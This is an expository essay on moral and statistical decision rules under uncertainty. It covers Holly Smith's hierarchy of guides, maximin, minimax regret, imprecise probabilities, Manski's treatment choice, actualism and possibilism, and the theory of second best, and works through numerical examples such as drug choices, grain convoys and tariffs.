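Two of these measures correspond to familiar advice. Maximising the agreement rate means doing what is most likely to be right, and minimising expected regret means maximising expected value. Philosophers have proposed each as the one rule for uncertain agents. Smith rejects both because a set of guides has to meet two requirements. It should recommend acts that seem reasonable or wise given what the agent believes, and it should give her some guidance whenever she has to decide. Smith calls the second requirement Guidance Adequacy.

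Bertrand Russell defined the wisest act as the one that will probably turn out best. Smith tests this definition with the case of a doctor, Sue, whose patient Ron has a moderately serious ailment. Drug X would cure him partially. Drug Y has an 80 percent chance of curing him completely and a 20 percent chance of killing him. Without treatment the ailment would be permanent. The first three columns of figures are Smith's, and the others follow from them.

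| Treatment | Y would cure (0.8) | Y would kill (0.2) | Expected value | Agreement rate | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −500 | −500 | −500 | 0 | 1,320 |
| Drug X | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 720 |
| Drug Y | 1,000 | −25,000 | −4,200 | 0.8 | 5,020 |

Drug Y is four times as likely as X to be the best choice, but Sue should prescribe X. The rule "do what is most likely to be right" gives the wrong answer because it leaves out how bad the unlikely outcome is. With these values, Sue would have to be more than 96.5 percent sure that Y was the cure for Y to have a higher expected value than X.

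The agreement rate also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the pharmacy gets a drug Z, which would cure Ron if Y would kill him and kill him if Y would cure him. Drug X is now certain not to be the best drug for Ron, just as drug B is certain not to be the best for Jill. Its agreement rate falls from 0.2 to 0 and its expected regret rises from 720 to 900, but its expected value is still 100 and it is still the sensible choice.

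Maximising expected value gives the right answer in Sue's case, and Smith accepts that it is often the correct principle. But she objects that many agents cannot use it, as Feldman's million alternatives illustrate. An adviser could tell them the expected values, but she says such advisers are rare when decisions are complex.

A decision theorist might reply that everyone already maximises expected value. Well-known proofs show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions of rationality will choose as if she were doing so, with probabilities and values that we could infer from her choices. Smith gives three answers. First, these probabilities and values are hidden dispositions, and it takes an agent a good deal of work to discover her own. Second, the values her choices reveal may not be the moral values she is trying to promote. Third, if a rational agent will maximise expected value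 whatever she does, telling her so doesn't help her decide.

In *The Hybrid Solution to the Problems of Error and Uncertainty*, a chapter of *Making Morality Work*, Smith finds "Try to do what is right" inadequate too, partly because it needs richer beliefs than many agents have. Jill, for example, can try to give the best drug only if she has some idea of which bottle might contain it. Giving A or C could count as trying, because she thinks either might be the best, but giving B could not, because she knows it isn't. If "trying" just means taking the option most likely to succeed, the advice repeats Russell's mistake. If it means acting sensibly in view of the risks, Jill needs another rule to work out what is sensible. In the same chapter, Smith also rejects more sophisticated single guides from Feldman and the philosopher John Pollock.

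Another proposal is to do what would be right if the facts were as the agent believes them to be. This works for Tom, who believes outright that the lifts will fail. Smith contrasts him with another guard, Pete, who thinks that people have a 20 percent chance of escaping by lift and a 50 percent chance by the stairs. Pete should recommend the stairs. But his moral code requires only that he save the people in the building and does not cover chances of saving them, so it does not settle which exit to recommend, even if his probabilities are correct.

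Good advice in complicated cases depends on information that some agents lack, but a guide simple enough for everyone leaves out information that other agents could use. This is a strong reason to have several guides, as long as agents can tell which one to use.

### Descending the hierarchy

Smith arranges her guides in a hierarchy, which Graham describes from the top down. Guide 0 has the same content as the ideal rule. Guide 1 is to maximise expected deontic value, where an act's deontic value is the moral weight that the theory gives it. If $D(a,s)$ is the deontic value of act $a$ in state $s$, the agent chooses the act with the highest value of

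$$\sum_s p(s)\,D(a,s)$$

An act-utilitarian equates an act's deontic value with its utility. A follower of W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties to weigh against each other, bases it on the weights of the duties that the act fulfils or breaks. *Multiple-Rule Hybrid Solutions to the Problems of Error and Uncertainty*, the next chapter of Smith's book, outlines a hierarchy for each kind of theory.

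Guides lower in the ranking need less information. Smith's examples include satisficing (choosing an act that is good enough) and choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The last guide permits any act the agent believes she can perform. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, paraphrases it as "do something you can". It is so permissive because an agent who knows nothing relevant about her options has no grounds for excluding any.

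The agent starts at guide 0 and moves down until she reaches a guide she can use. Suppose three aid officers, Dora, Emil and Gwen, each have to choose how to send grain to a town beyond a mountain pass. They want to deliver as much as possible, and they all know how many tonnes would arrive:

| Transport | Pass clear | Pass under snow |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries | 100 | 0 |
| Tracked vehicles | 80 | 40 |
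| Ferry | 50 | 50 |

Dora saw the pass this morning and believes it is clear, so she can use guide 0 and sends the lorries. Emil has only a forecast of equal chances of snow and a clear pass, so he can't use guide 0 but can use guide 1. The expected deliveries are 50 tonnes by lorry, 60 by tracked vehicle and 50 by ferry, so he sends the tracked vehicles. Gwen has no idea how likely snow is, so she moves past guide 1 to the guide about worst outcomes and hires the ferry. A colleague who didn't even know the table's figures might have to use the last guide, and could then choose any of the three.

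According to Smith, each officer has done what is subjectively right by following the highest-ranked guide they could use. If the pass is clear, Dora delivers 100 tonnes, Emil 80 and Gwen 50, so higher-ranked guides produce better results. But if snow has fallen since Dora looked, she delivers nothing, Emil 40 tonnes and Gwen 50. The hierarchy was designed to handle uncertainty, and it does not protect Dora from acting on a mistaken belief.

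The highest usable guide can change within minutes. Suppose Emil has all the probabilities and quantities but hasn't yet calculated the expected values. Smith holds that an act is not subjectively right under guide 1 until the agent believes that it has the highest expected value. Until Emil does the calculation, he should use a lower guide, which might be Gwen's. Smith admits that this seems odd when the calculation is so short, but other implications of a person's beliefs can take years to discover. If Emil has a minute to do the calculation, he should do it.

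People can also fail to use a guide because they don't know their own minds. Smith describes a mother, Allison, who recognises in her heart that her daughter has a learning disability but cannot face it, and would sincerely deny believing it. She cannot use a guide that depends on this belief while she is unable to draw on it. Smith argues that such a person can still move down to a guide that depends on beliefs she can draw on. So the hierarchy gives Allison guidance, though perhaps worse than her own evidence would support.

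### What puts one guide above another?

The procedure works only if the guides are ranked. Smith wrote in 2010 that ranking them requires a normative standard, which she left for another occasion. She suggested only that maximising expected utility "arguably" ranks above minimising the largest possible loss. Graham writes that Smith's 2018 book does not complete the hierarchy either, and that she does not claim to be able to.

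She does report one common standard, judging a guide by what people would actually do if they tried to follow it. An act-utilitarian who accepted this standard might rank "don't kill innocent people" above "maximise expected utility". People are more likely to have true beliefs about whether an act would kill an innocent person than about its total effects, so they might produce more utility by following the simpler rule. But to rank guides this way, an agent would have to know how often people misapply each one, and few people know this.

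In *Multiple-Rule Hybrid Solutions to the Problems of Error and Uncertainty*, Smith orders the guides on deontic grounds, so when an agent can use more than one, the guide that is morally best to use takes priority. *Making Morality Work* also considers constraining the standard for guides so that agents can have degrees of belief about which guide is correct. This constraint is for agents who are uncertain about the ranking itself. Their uncertainty creates a regress that Smith has to address separately.

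Expected regret gives a good reason to rank guide 1 above every guide that uses less information. If an agent's probabilities and values are right, the act with the highest expected value always has the lowest expected regret, so no guide has a lower expected regret than guide 1. Below guide 1, expected regret does not produce a fixed order, because the guide that does better in one case can do much worse in another. For Sue, looking at worst outcomes leads to drug X, with an expected regret of 720, while doing what is most likely to be right leads to drug Y, with 5,020. But if the mountain pass has a 90 percent chance of being clear, looking at worst outcomes leads to the ferry, with an expected regret of 45 tonnes, while doing what is most likely to be right leads to the lorries, with an expected regret of only 5 tonnes.

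Smith attaches each hierarchy to a moral theory, but these figures suggest that the lower guides also need to suit the type of decision. A hospital where mistakes can kill could reasonably rank caution above the best bet, while an aid agency that sends many convoys might do the opposite, even if both hold the same moral theory.

Smith notes that her definition also needs further work for agents who know the expected values of some acts but not of others. Suppose Emil knows what the lorries and the ferry would deliver but has no figures for the tracked vehicles. He cannot tell which of the three has the highest expected value, so he cannot use guide 1 to choose among them. If he moves down to a guide that ignores probabilities, he wastes what he knows about the lorries and the ferry. He could apply guide 1 to those two alone, but then he would miss the best option, the tracked vehicles.

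Graham wonders whether anyone could comprehend so many guides, of which there might be infinitely many, though he sets the worry aside. A short list would avoid this problem. Its gaps would sometimes force people to use a lower-ranked guide that ignores something they know, but they could remember the list.

### Who does the scoring?

Jill and the aid officers have to choose under pressure, but someone else can compare the rules beforehand. The aid agency could look through its records of past convoys, work out what each rule would have delivered, and print the results as a ranked list. An officer then only needs to find the first rule on the list that she can apply, without having to calculate or understand expected regret.

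The agency can also check how often officers' confident beliefs are wrong, which an officer cannot easily see in herself. Suppose the records show that when officers are sure the pass is clear, they are right only 60 percent of the time. Over many such trips, the lorries would deliver an average of 60 tonnes, the tracked vehicles 64 and the ferry 50. The agency should therefore tell officers who feel sure to send tracked vehicles, even though lorries would be the best choice on most trips. The lorries have the highest average only if the officers are right more than two thirds of the time.

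The instruction lowers the average tonnage when an officer is unusually reliable. If Dora is right 95 percent of the time, her lorries would average 95 tonnes and the tracked vehicles 78, so overruling her would lose the agency 17 tonnes per trip on average. The agency could keep separate records for each officer, or let officers with good records use the lorries.

Smith ranks guides for a different purpose. She asks what an agent should do given the agent's beliefs when deciding, and whether we can blame the agent for doing it. Dora may be blameless for sending the lorries even if the agency is right to change its instructions. Smith defines subjective rightness by the agent's beliefs at the time, but she notes that advisers and onlookers can judge an act by their own beliefs, and that the agent can judge it differently later.

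Smith rejects guides based on what it would be reasonable to believe, because people in a hurry rarely ask themselves this and may not know the answer if they do. Wording the guides this way makes even the last one harder to use, since it then permits only acts that it would be reasonable for the agent to believe she can perform. The agency can work out in advance what is reasonable to believe and give officers a rule based on things they can observe, such as treating any sighting more than six hours old as uncertain.

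Ranking rules this way depends on the agency finding out afterwards whether the pass was clear. An adviser ranking rules for the parents choosing between two schools could not collect such a record, but could estimate the missing results from other children or with a model. Any regret figure would then depend on those estimates, and a rule might score well only because it relied on the same mistaken assumption as the adviser.

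## Which rules remain when there are no probabilities?

Gwen, the aid officer who had no idea how likely snow was, hired the ferry because its worst outcome was the least bad. Other rules also work without probabilities. If she had minimised her maximum regret, she would have sent the tracked vehicles, which could fall at most 20 tonnes short of the best choice, while the ferry could fall 50 tonnes short. An agent without probabilities can't choose between such rules by calculating which has the lowest expected regret.

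### Four rules on one table

An agent has to choose between three acts. She knows what each would be worth in two possible states, but not which state is more likely.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Worst outcome | Maximum regret | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| Y | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Z | 65 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 47.5 |

Under *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied for people who lack probabilities, she chooses the act with the best worst outcome, which is Y because it guarantees 45. Under *minimax regret*, she chooses the act with the smallest maximum regret, which is Z. Under *Laplace's rule*, she treats the states as equally likely and chooses X.

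The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between hope and caution. The agent picks a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and scores each act by its best and worst outcomes:

$$H(a) = \alpha \max_s v(a,s) + (1-\alpha)\min_s v(a,s)$$

She takes Y if $\alpha$ is below about 0.43, X if it is above about 0.46, and Z in between. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives maximin. With only two states, setting it to one half gives the same answer as Laplace's rule, but with more states Hurwicz's rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. The agent cannot work out from the table what $\alpha$ should be.

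Maximin is the most cautious of the four rules. If X were worth a million in state 1, a maximin agent would still take Y, while someone minimising maximum regret would switch to X. Laplace's rule avoids this caution, but only by supplying the probabilities that the agent said she lacked. Manski notes that Bayesian statisticians often recommend a default distribution in this situation but have never agreed on which one, and the choice affects the decision. A flat distribution may not be well defined for some large state spaces.

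### An option that nobody takes

Now suppose a fourth act, W, becomes available, worth 20 in state 1 and 90 in state 2. W raises the best achievable result in state 2 from 45 to 90, which changes the regrets.

| Act | Maximum regret without W | Maximum regret with W |
|---|---|---|
| X | 45 | 90 |
| Y | 55 | 55 |
| Z | 35 | 60 |
| W | not available | 80 |

An agent who minimises maximum regret now switches from Z to Y, although she doesn't want W and nothing about Y or Z has changed. Under maximin she still takes Y. Under Laplace's rule she switches to W, which has the highest average.

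The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this kind of switch in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski observes that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own sense of what was reasonable, though some later theorists, such as Ken Binmore, have agreed with Chernoff. Amartya Sen replied in 1993 that such a condition cannot discredit a rule by itself, because the condition's force depends on the context of the decision. Manski argues that a violation matters only if it lowers welfare. When minimax regret selects a single act, that act is never dominated, so no other available act was certain to be better for the agent who switches to Y.

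The defenders are right that W is relevant to someone who cares about falling short of what she could have achieved. With W available, Z falls 60 short of the best act in state 2, instead of 15. But an adviser who prefers Y can still get it chosen by adding W to the list, even if he knows that nobody will take W. Anyone using minimax regret therefore needs some control over which options go on the list.

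### No rule meets every condition

In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor compared these four rules against a list of conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. Each rule satisfies only some of them. The table gives one failure for each rule, using the original three acts unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | A condition it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Describing one state as two identical states should not matter | Splitting state 2 in two changes the averages to 33.3, 45 and 41.7, so Y replaces X |
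| Maximin | Adding the same amount to every act in one state should not matter | Adding 100 to every act in state 2 makes the worst outcomes 100, 45 and 65, so X replaces Y |
| Hurwicz | An even mixture of two equally good acts should be no worse than either | With three states, (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0) score the same, but their mixture (50, 50, 0) scores half as much |
| Minimax regret | A new act should not change the order of the old ones | Adding W puts Y ahead of Z |

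Milnor also showed that Laplace's rule is the only one that ranks all the acts, ignores the labels on the states, respects dominance, and passes both the test about added amounts and the test about new acts. Any other rule therefore fails at least one of these conditions. Using Laplace's rule requires deciding what counts as one state, and that decision can change which act the rule selects.

How much each rule's failure matters depends on the setting. If an interested party describes the possible states, Laplace's rule is easy to manipulate, because that party can divide up the states that favour their preferred act. If they propose the options instead, minimax regret is more vulnerable.

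### When the evidence gives a range

Agents often know something about the probabilities but not their exact values. Forecasters might agree that the probability of state 1 is between 0.44 and 0.60 but refuse to be more precise. The agent can represent this with *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability functions instead of one. The three original acts then have a range of expected values.

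| Act | Expected value if state 1 has probability 0.44 | Expected value if state 1 has probability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 44 | 60 |
| Y | 45 | 45 |
| Z | 45.4 | 51 |

The *maximality* rule permits any act that no alternative beats on every probability function in the set. If $P$ is the set and $E_p$ is the expected value under one of its members, an act $a$ is ruled out only if there is some other act $b$ such that

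$$E_p[v(b,s)] > E_p[v(a,s)] \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } P$$

Maximality excludes Y, because Z has a higher expected value throughout the range. Both X and Z remain, since Z is better at the lower end and X at the upper end. If the range were 0.5 to 0.8, X would beat both other acts throughout and be the only one left. If it were 0 to 1, representing complete ignorance, the rule would permit all three. Maximality is therefore useful only to the extent that the evidence narrows the range, which is a serious limitation for an altruist thinking about the distant future.

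Maximality can also permit an act that is not the best on any probability function. Suppose W is available and the probability of state 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. W has the highest expected value when that probability is below about 0.53, and X has the highest above that. Y is never the best, but maximality still permits it because it beats W at the upper end of the range and X at the lower end. A stricter rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called E-admissibility, permits only W and X. An agent who wants a safe compromise, as Jill did with drug B, may prefer maximality.

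The agent still needs a rule to choose between the remaining acts. Economists have studied the rule of maximising the lowest expected value across the set of probabilities, which gives Z in the original example. Manski mentions a counterpart that minimises the highest expected regret, which is 25.2 for X and 27 for Z, so the agent takes X. When the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, these two rules become ordinary maximin and minimax regret. Partial information about probabilities has removed one act, but the two rules still lead to different choices between the other two.

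### Looking for an outcome that is good enough

Some planners look for an act that will be acceptable in most circumstances rather than the best act. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this *robust satisficing*. The agent decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that would produce it under the widest range of circumstances.

Planners who have a best guess but no probabilities can use info-gap decision theory, which *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* describes. They set a minimum acceptable result and work out how wrong the guess could be before each option fell below it. The same paper discusses the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan flood defences for London that would last a century. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. If the wall was too low, historic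 areas might flood, and if it was too high, the city would waste billions of pounds.

To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose a low wall would bring a net benefit of £10 billion if the sea rose as expected, and £0.2 billion less for each extra centimetre. A high wall would bring £7 billion, and £0.05 billion less for each extra centimetre. If the planners need at least £4 billion, the low wall can tolerate an error of 30 centimetres and the high wall 60, so they build the high wall. If they need £8 billion, the low wall can tolerate 10 centimetres, but the high wall falls short even if the guess is right. The choice switches when the required minimum is £6 billion. As with Hurwicz's $\alpha$, the planners have to set this minimum themselves.

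The RAND Corporation developed a more elaborate method called robust decision making. Analysts model the system on a computer and score each plan across a wide range of plausible futures, for example by regret or by the risk of flooding. They use the results to design better plans and repeat the process until further improvements are small or the analysis becomes too expensive. This gives planners options they might never have thought of. But if the analysts score plans by regret, each new plan can change the ranking of the old ones, as W did.

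*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises two challenges to robust satisficing, one of which is that it may depend on hidden probabilities. If one plan succeeds in 80 of 100 simulated futures and another in 70, preferring the first seems to assume that the futures are about equally likely. The wall example avoids this problem because the high wall reaches £4 billion in every case where the low wall does. But when each plan succeeds in some futures where the other fails, the planners need a reason to count every future equally, and doing so is close to using Laplace's rule.

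Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should settle for a good enough result instead of optimising in a way that accounts for robustness. Suppose two plans are good enough in every future, but one is better in all of them. A planner who looks only at the threshold has no reason to choose the better plan. She also ignores how badly a plan fails. With an unexpected rise of 100 centimetres, the low wall would lose £10 billion, but she would record only that it missed the target.

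*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends these methods as decision procedures, not as criteria of rightness. Large organisations have the resources for the modelling, and their staff may be able to agree on a plan without agreeing on probabilities. Treating robust satisficing as a procedure seems right, but planners should still check whether one of the plans that pass is clearly better than the rest.

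### Judging a rule before the data arrive

An agent who cannot give probabilities may still be able to collect evidence. Wald proposed that, before seeing the evidence, she judge her whole procedure for using it by its average performance in each possible state. She can then compare procedures by maximin, minimax regret or another criterion. This approach, the basis of *statistical decision theory*, requires probabilities for the data that each state would generate, but not for the states.

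Manski applies the theory to *treatment choice*, in which a planner uses data to choose treatments for a population. With two treatments, $a$ and $b$, the regret of a procedure in state $s$ is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice in } s) \times |v(a,s) - v(b,s)|$$

A conventional hypothesis test limits the probability of adopting a new treatment when it is no better than the old one, usually to 5 percent. It doesn't account for how much patients lose from that error, or from keeping the old treatment when the new one is better.

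Suppose a hospital's standard treatment cures half of all patients, and the hospital tries a new drug on ten people. Under a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, it would adopt the drug only after at least nine cures. If the drug's true cure rate were 77 percent, the hospital would reject it about 71 percent of the time, losing 27 cures per 100 patients each time it did. The average loss, or regret, would be about 19 cures per 100 patients, which is the maximum for this test. If the hospital instead chose whichever treatment had the better success rate and tossed a coin after exactly five cures, its maximum regret would be less than 3 cures per 100 patients.

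Under the *empirical success rule*, the planner chooses the treatment with the best average result in the data. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov compared this rule with common tests over a wide range of trial sizes and designs, and found that it always came much closer to the best possible results. If the planner is concerned that a new drug could have unknown side effects, she can include that concern in the values of the treatments instead of using a test to guard against it. Others can then see how much weight she gives it.

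Maximin works badly here because under it the hospital would never adopt the new drug, whatever the trial showed. In some possible states, the drug is worse than standard care but could look better in a trial by chance. Any procedure that sometimes adopts the drug does worse in those states than one that never does. Leonard Savage, who introduced the idea of regret into statistics, called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because it could make experiments useless.

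### Treating an estimate as the truth

The empirical success rule is a form of as-if optimisation, because the planner treats the success rates in the data as the true ones. The rule works well in a randomised trial because chance decides who gets which treatment. It can go badly wrong when the people who received one treatment differ from those who received the other.

Manski illustrates this with a 1998 study, written with the criminologist Daniel Nagin, of boys convicted of offences in Utah. Judges sentenced 11 percent of them to confinement, and 23 percent of this group did not reoffend within two years. Of the other 89 percent, 41 percent did not reoffend. A planner who assumed that the judges had sentenced at random would conclude that not confining offenders was better.

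But the judges may have confined the boys who were most likely to reoffend. Without an assumption about how the judges chose, the data give only a range for each policy. If the state confined everyone, the successes would be the known ones among the 11 percent who were confined, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 89 percent. The same reasoning gives a narrower range for confining nobody.

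| Policy | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Confine nobody | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Minimax regret therefore favours confining everyone, while as-if optimisation and maximin both favour confining nobody. Maximin does so because the worst case from confining nobody (0.36) is better than the worst case from confining everyone (0.03).

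Manski argues that a planner should judge a procedure by how it performs in every state she considers possible, not just those where her model is correct. The Utah figures support that argument more strongly than they support confinement. Confinement does well by minimax regret mainly because the judges rarely used it, so most boys' outcomes under confinement are unknown and could be good. If half the boys had been confined, with the same two success rates, minimax regret would have favoured confining nobody. The calculation also ignores the boys' liberty and the cost of confinement, and a planner who included either could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

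Missing answers in surveys cause a similar problem. Suppose a planner wants to predict a yes-or-no outcome, scored 1 or 0, but only half the population will answer her questions. If she samples 100 people and uses the average of the answers she gets, she assumes the others would have answered the same way. Manski calculates that the largest possible mean squared error of her estimate of the population average is 0.24. If she instead gives the missing half a value of 0.5, the largest error falls to 0.062. With a sample of 25, it would be 0.066. Quadrupling the sample hardly helps because most of the possible error comes from the people who don't answer.

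### Splitting a population between treatments

A planner who treats many people doesn't have to give them all the same treatment. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) makes this option central to his case for minimax regret. If the planner gives everyone treatment A and B is better, the whole population gets the worse treatment. If she splits the population between A and B, some people are certain to get the worse treatment, but not everyone will.

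Let $M(A)$ be the largest amount by which A could be better than B, and $M(B)$ the largest amount by which B could be better than A. The share of the population that should get B under minimax regret is

$$\delta = \frac{M(B)}{M(A) + M(B)}$$

In Utah, this would mean sentencing a randomly chosen 55 percent of offenders to confinement and leaving the rest unconfined. The maximum regret would be about 0.25, compared with 0.45 for confining everyone. The formula also applies to acts X and W from the earlier example. If the agent can divide her resources between them, she should put about 53 percent into W and the rest into X. Her maximum regret would then be about 42, compared with 55 for Y, the act she chose when she had to take a single one.

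Many people would find a sentencing lottery unfair. Manski reports that proposals to diversify treatments are controversial, though nobody objects when investors diversify their portfolios. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment, so the planner treats people equally beforehand, even if their treatment later differs. That answer is more convincing for two medicines of uncertain merit than for sentencing, where the people who lose the lottery are confined. When new groups arrive over time, splitting each one also creates a randomised experiment, and the planner can use the results to adjust the shares for the next group.

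Manski's recent work on drug doses shows how a modest assumption can narrow the possible outcomes of an untested option. Companies often test a cancer drug only at zero and at the highest dose patients can tolerate. Doctors have no trial results for a half dose, but they can usually assume that a larger dose is both more effective and more toxic. This assumption limits how good the half dose could be.

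For example, suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, no drug is worth 0.4, the full dose is worth 0.6, and the half dose, which nobody has tested, is worth something between 0.5 and 0.8. A health agency that minimises maximum regret would give the half dose to two thirds of patients and the full dose to the rest. A doctor with one patient has to choose a single option. The half dose could be at most 0.1 worse than the full dose, while the full dose could be up to 0.2 worse than the half dose, so a doctor following the same rule would prescribe the half dose.

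Manski considers small maximum regret desirable because a policy that has it does nearly as well in every possible state as the best policy for that state. He acknowledges two unsolved difficulties. Exact computation can be too hard, as it is for a health agency dividing patients among four or more doses, though the agency can approximate the answer. It is also hard to decide which states to count as possible. Stronger assumptions rule out states and so reduce the calculated regret, but the improvement is illusory if the assumptions are false. He recommends starting with assumptions that almost everyone accepts and adding more doubtful ones in stages, so that readers can see which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

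### When every rule is admissible

Before choosing between maximin and minimax regret, a planner would ideally discard dominated procedures, which Wald called *inadmissible*. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows that this test sometimes rules out no procedures.

In their setting, a government must choose between a new policy and the status quo. The data are normally distributed, but even unlimited data might not reveal which choice is better. In a simplified version of their main example, the government has an estimate of the policy's effect in one foreign country. It assumes the effect at home differs from the effect abroad by at most $k$. If $k$ is 2 and the true effect abroad is 1, the effect at home could be anywhere from −1 to 3.

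When the data are normally distributed, no procedure dominates another. To dominate procedure C, procedure D must never do worse than C. Consider a true effect abroad of 1, which leaves the sign of the effect at home uncertain. If D adopts the policy more often than C, it does worse in the states where the policy is harmful at home, and if it adopts the policy less often, it does worse in the states where the policy is beneficial. D must therefore adopt the policy exactly as often as C, and the same is true for every foreign effect that leaves the sign at home uncertain. With normal data, two procedures can match over a whole range of effects only if they are the same procedure, apart from differences that occur with probability zero, so D cannot do better than C.

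Even the procedure "adopt the policy only if it did terribly abroad" is admissible. If the data determined the effect at home, the government could discard every procedure except those that adopt the policy when the estimate is above some cut-off. The admissibility result covers many distributions besides the normal one, but not all. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example with evenly spread errors in which tossing a coin is inadmissible. In their main setting, though, a procedure's admissibility gives the government no reason to choose it.

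They then consider the two other standard criteria, maximin and minimax regret. Under maximin, the government should keep the status quo whatever the data show, as the hospital would. Minimax regret does use the data, but it no longer gives a unique answer when $k$ is more than about 1.25 times the standard error of the foreign estimate. Infinitely many procedures then have the smallest possible maximum regret. Any of these that never reduces adoption in response to a higher estimate must sometimes split the population or choose at random.

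These procedures can lead to different choices. With a standard error of 1, a $k$ of 2 and a foreign estimate of 2, one optimal procedure assigns the policy to about 95 percent of the population and another assigns it to everyone. Both have a maximum regret of 1.

Since many governments dislike randomising, Montiel Olea and colleagues look for the optimal procedure that does so least often. They consider procedures that treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically and whose adoption rates rise most steeply around zero. Within this class, exactly one procedure randomises over the smallest range of estimates. If $Y$ is the foreign estimate, the share of the population that gets the policy is

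$$d(Y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } Y < -\rho \\ \dfrac{Y + \rho}{2\rho} & \text{if } -\rho \le Y \le \rho \\ 1 & \text{if } Y > \rho \end{cases}$$

The cut-off $\rho$ depends on $k$ and the standard error, and in this example it is about 1.88. The government would therefore apply the policy to about 77 percent of the population if the estimate were 1, and to everyone if it were above 1.88.

A government that refuses to randomise could use a simpler rule and adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive. In this example, that would raise its maximum regret only from 1 to about 1.05, but if $k$ were 10, the increase would be from 5 to about 7.9. The less informative a foreign result is about the effect at home, the more the government reduces its maximum regret by splitting the population.

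## Is the rule most like the ideal the best substitute?

An agent who cannot do everything the ideal rule requires may decide to do as much of it as she can. Professor Procrastinate is the standard example of how this can go wrong. He receives an invitation to review a book and is the best person for the job. Ideally, he would accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and the book would get no review at all, which Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, describes as the worst that can happen. With some illustrative values, his options look like this:

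| Plan | Parts of the ideal plan it keeps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and write | 2 | 100 |
| Accept and not write | 1 | 0 |
| Decline | 0 | 60 |

If he will not write, accepting is the worst thing he can do, even though it keeps half of the ideal plan. Declining keeps none of the plan but is worth 60 more. If he is unsure whether he will write, accepting has an expected value of 100 times the probability that he does, so he should accept only if that probability is above 0.6.

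The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith, in which a graduate student asks a professor for comments on a paper. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defended *actualism*, the view that an agent's obligations depend partly on what she would in fact do later. Actualism implies that Procrastinate ought to say no. It also implies that he ought to say yes and then write, because that is the best thing he can do overall. He can't do both, but Jackson and Pargetter argue, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to say no only because he would not write, so if he did say yes and write, that reason would disappear.

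*Possibilists*, who include Zimmerman, hold that the professor ought to accept the invitation, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform. This view has some appeal when the obstacle is his own laziness, since actualism seems to excuse him because of a fault he could correct. But an editor who knows his record should invite someone else, whatever the professor's obligations are. The encyclopedia notes that ignorance or lack of skill can create the same kind of case, and then the possibilist verdict is harder to act on. For example, a novice surgeon who can make the first incision but doesn't know how to finish the operation should not begin.

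### When one condition of an optimum fails

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a related result in 1956, now known as the *theory of the second best*. Economists already knew that perfectly competitive markets would be efficient under certain conditions, but real markets never meet all of them. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that governments should not necessarily try to meet as many of these conditions as possible. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey acknowledges that Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had noticed the point earlier.

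Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its use in economics. An agent chooses amounts of several things, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, to maximise a value $F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. She faces a limit, $G(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$, because having more of one thing means having less of another. Write $F_i$ for the extra value from a little more of $x_i$, and $G_i$ for how much of the limit it uses up. At the best point, every $x_i$ satisfies

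$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

The left side is the rate at which she could exchange $x_i$ for $x_n$ without gaining or losing value. The right side is the rate at which the limit allows her to exchange them. If the two rates differed, she could gain value by exchanging a little of $x_i$ for $x_n$, or the reverse.

Now suppose that an added constraint forces one pair to violate its condition, so that $F_1/F_n = k\,G_1/G_n$ with $k$ different from 1. Maximising $F$ under this constraint generally means violating the conditions for the other pairs too, even though the agent could still meet them. Changing $x_2$, for instance, may alter the marginal value of $x_1$, so she can reduce the damage from the pair she cannot correct by moving $x_2$ away from the amount that satisfies its own condition.

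Lipsey illustrates this with a small country that produces good X and imports Y and Z. It has a fixed tariff on Z, so its people buy too little Z and too much X. The ideal policy would have no tariffs, but with the tariff on Z fixed, the best tariff on Y depends on how people use the goods. If they consume Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y to encourage them to buy more Z. If they consume Y together with X, it should tax Y even more heavily than Z. If Y is a substitute for both, the best tariff is somewhere between zero and the tariff on Z.

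Lipsey also gives a formula for welfare when people spend a third of their income on each good. Suppose the fixed tariff on Z is 100 percent, and set welfare under free trade at 100.

| Tariff on Y | Welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2 |
| 33 percent | 96.1 |
| 100 percent | 94.5 |

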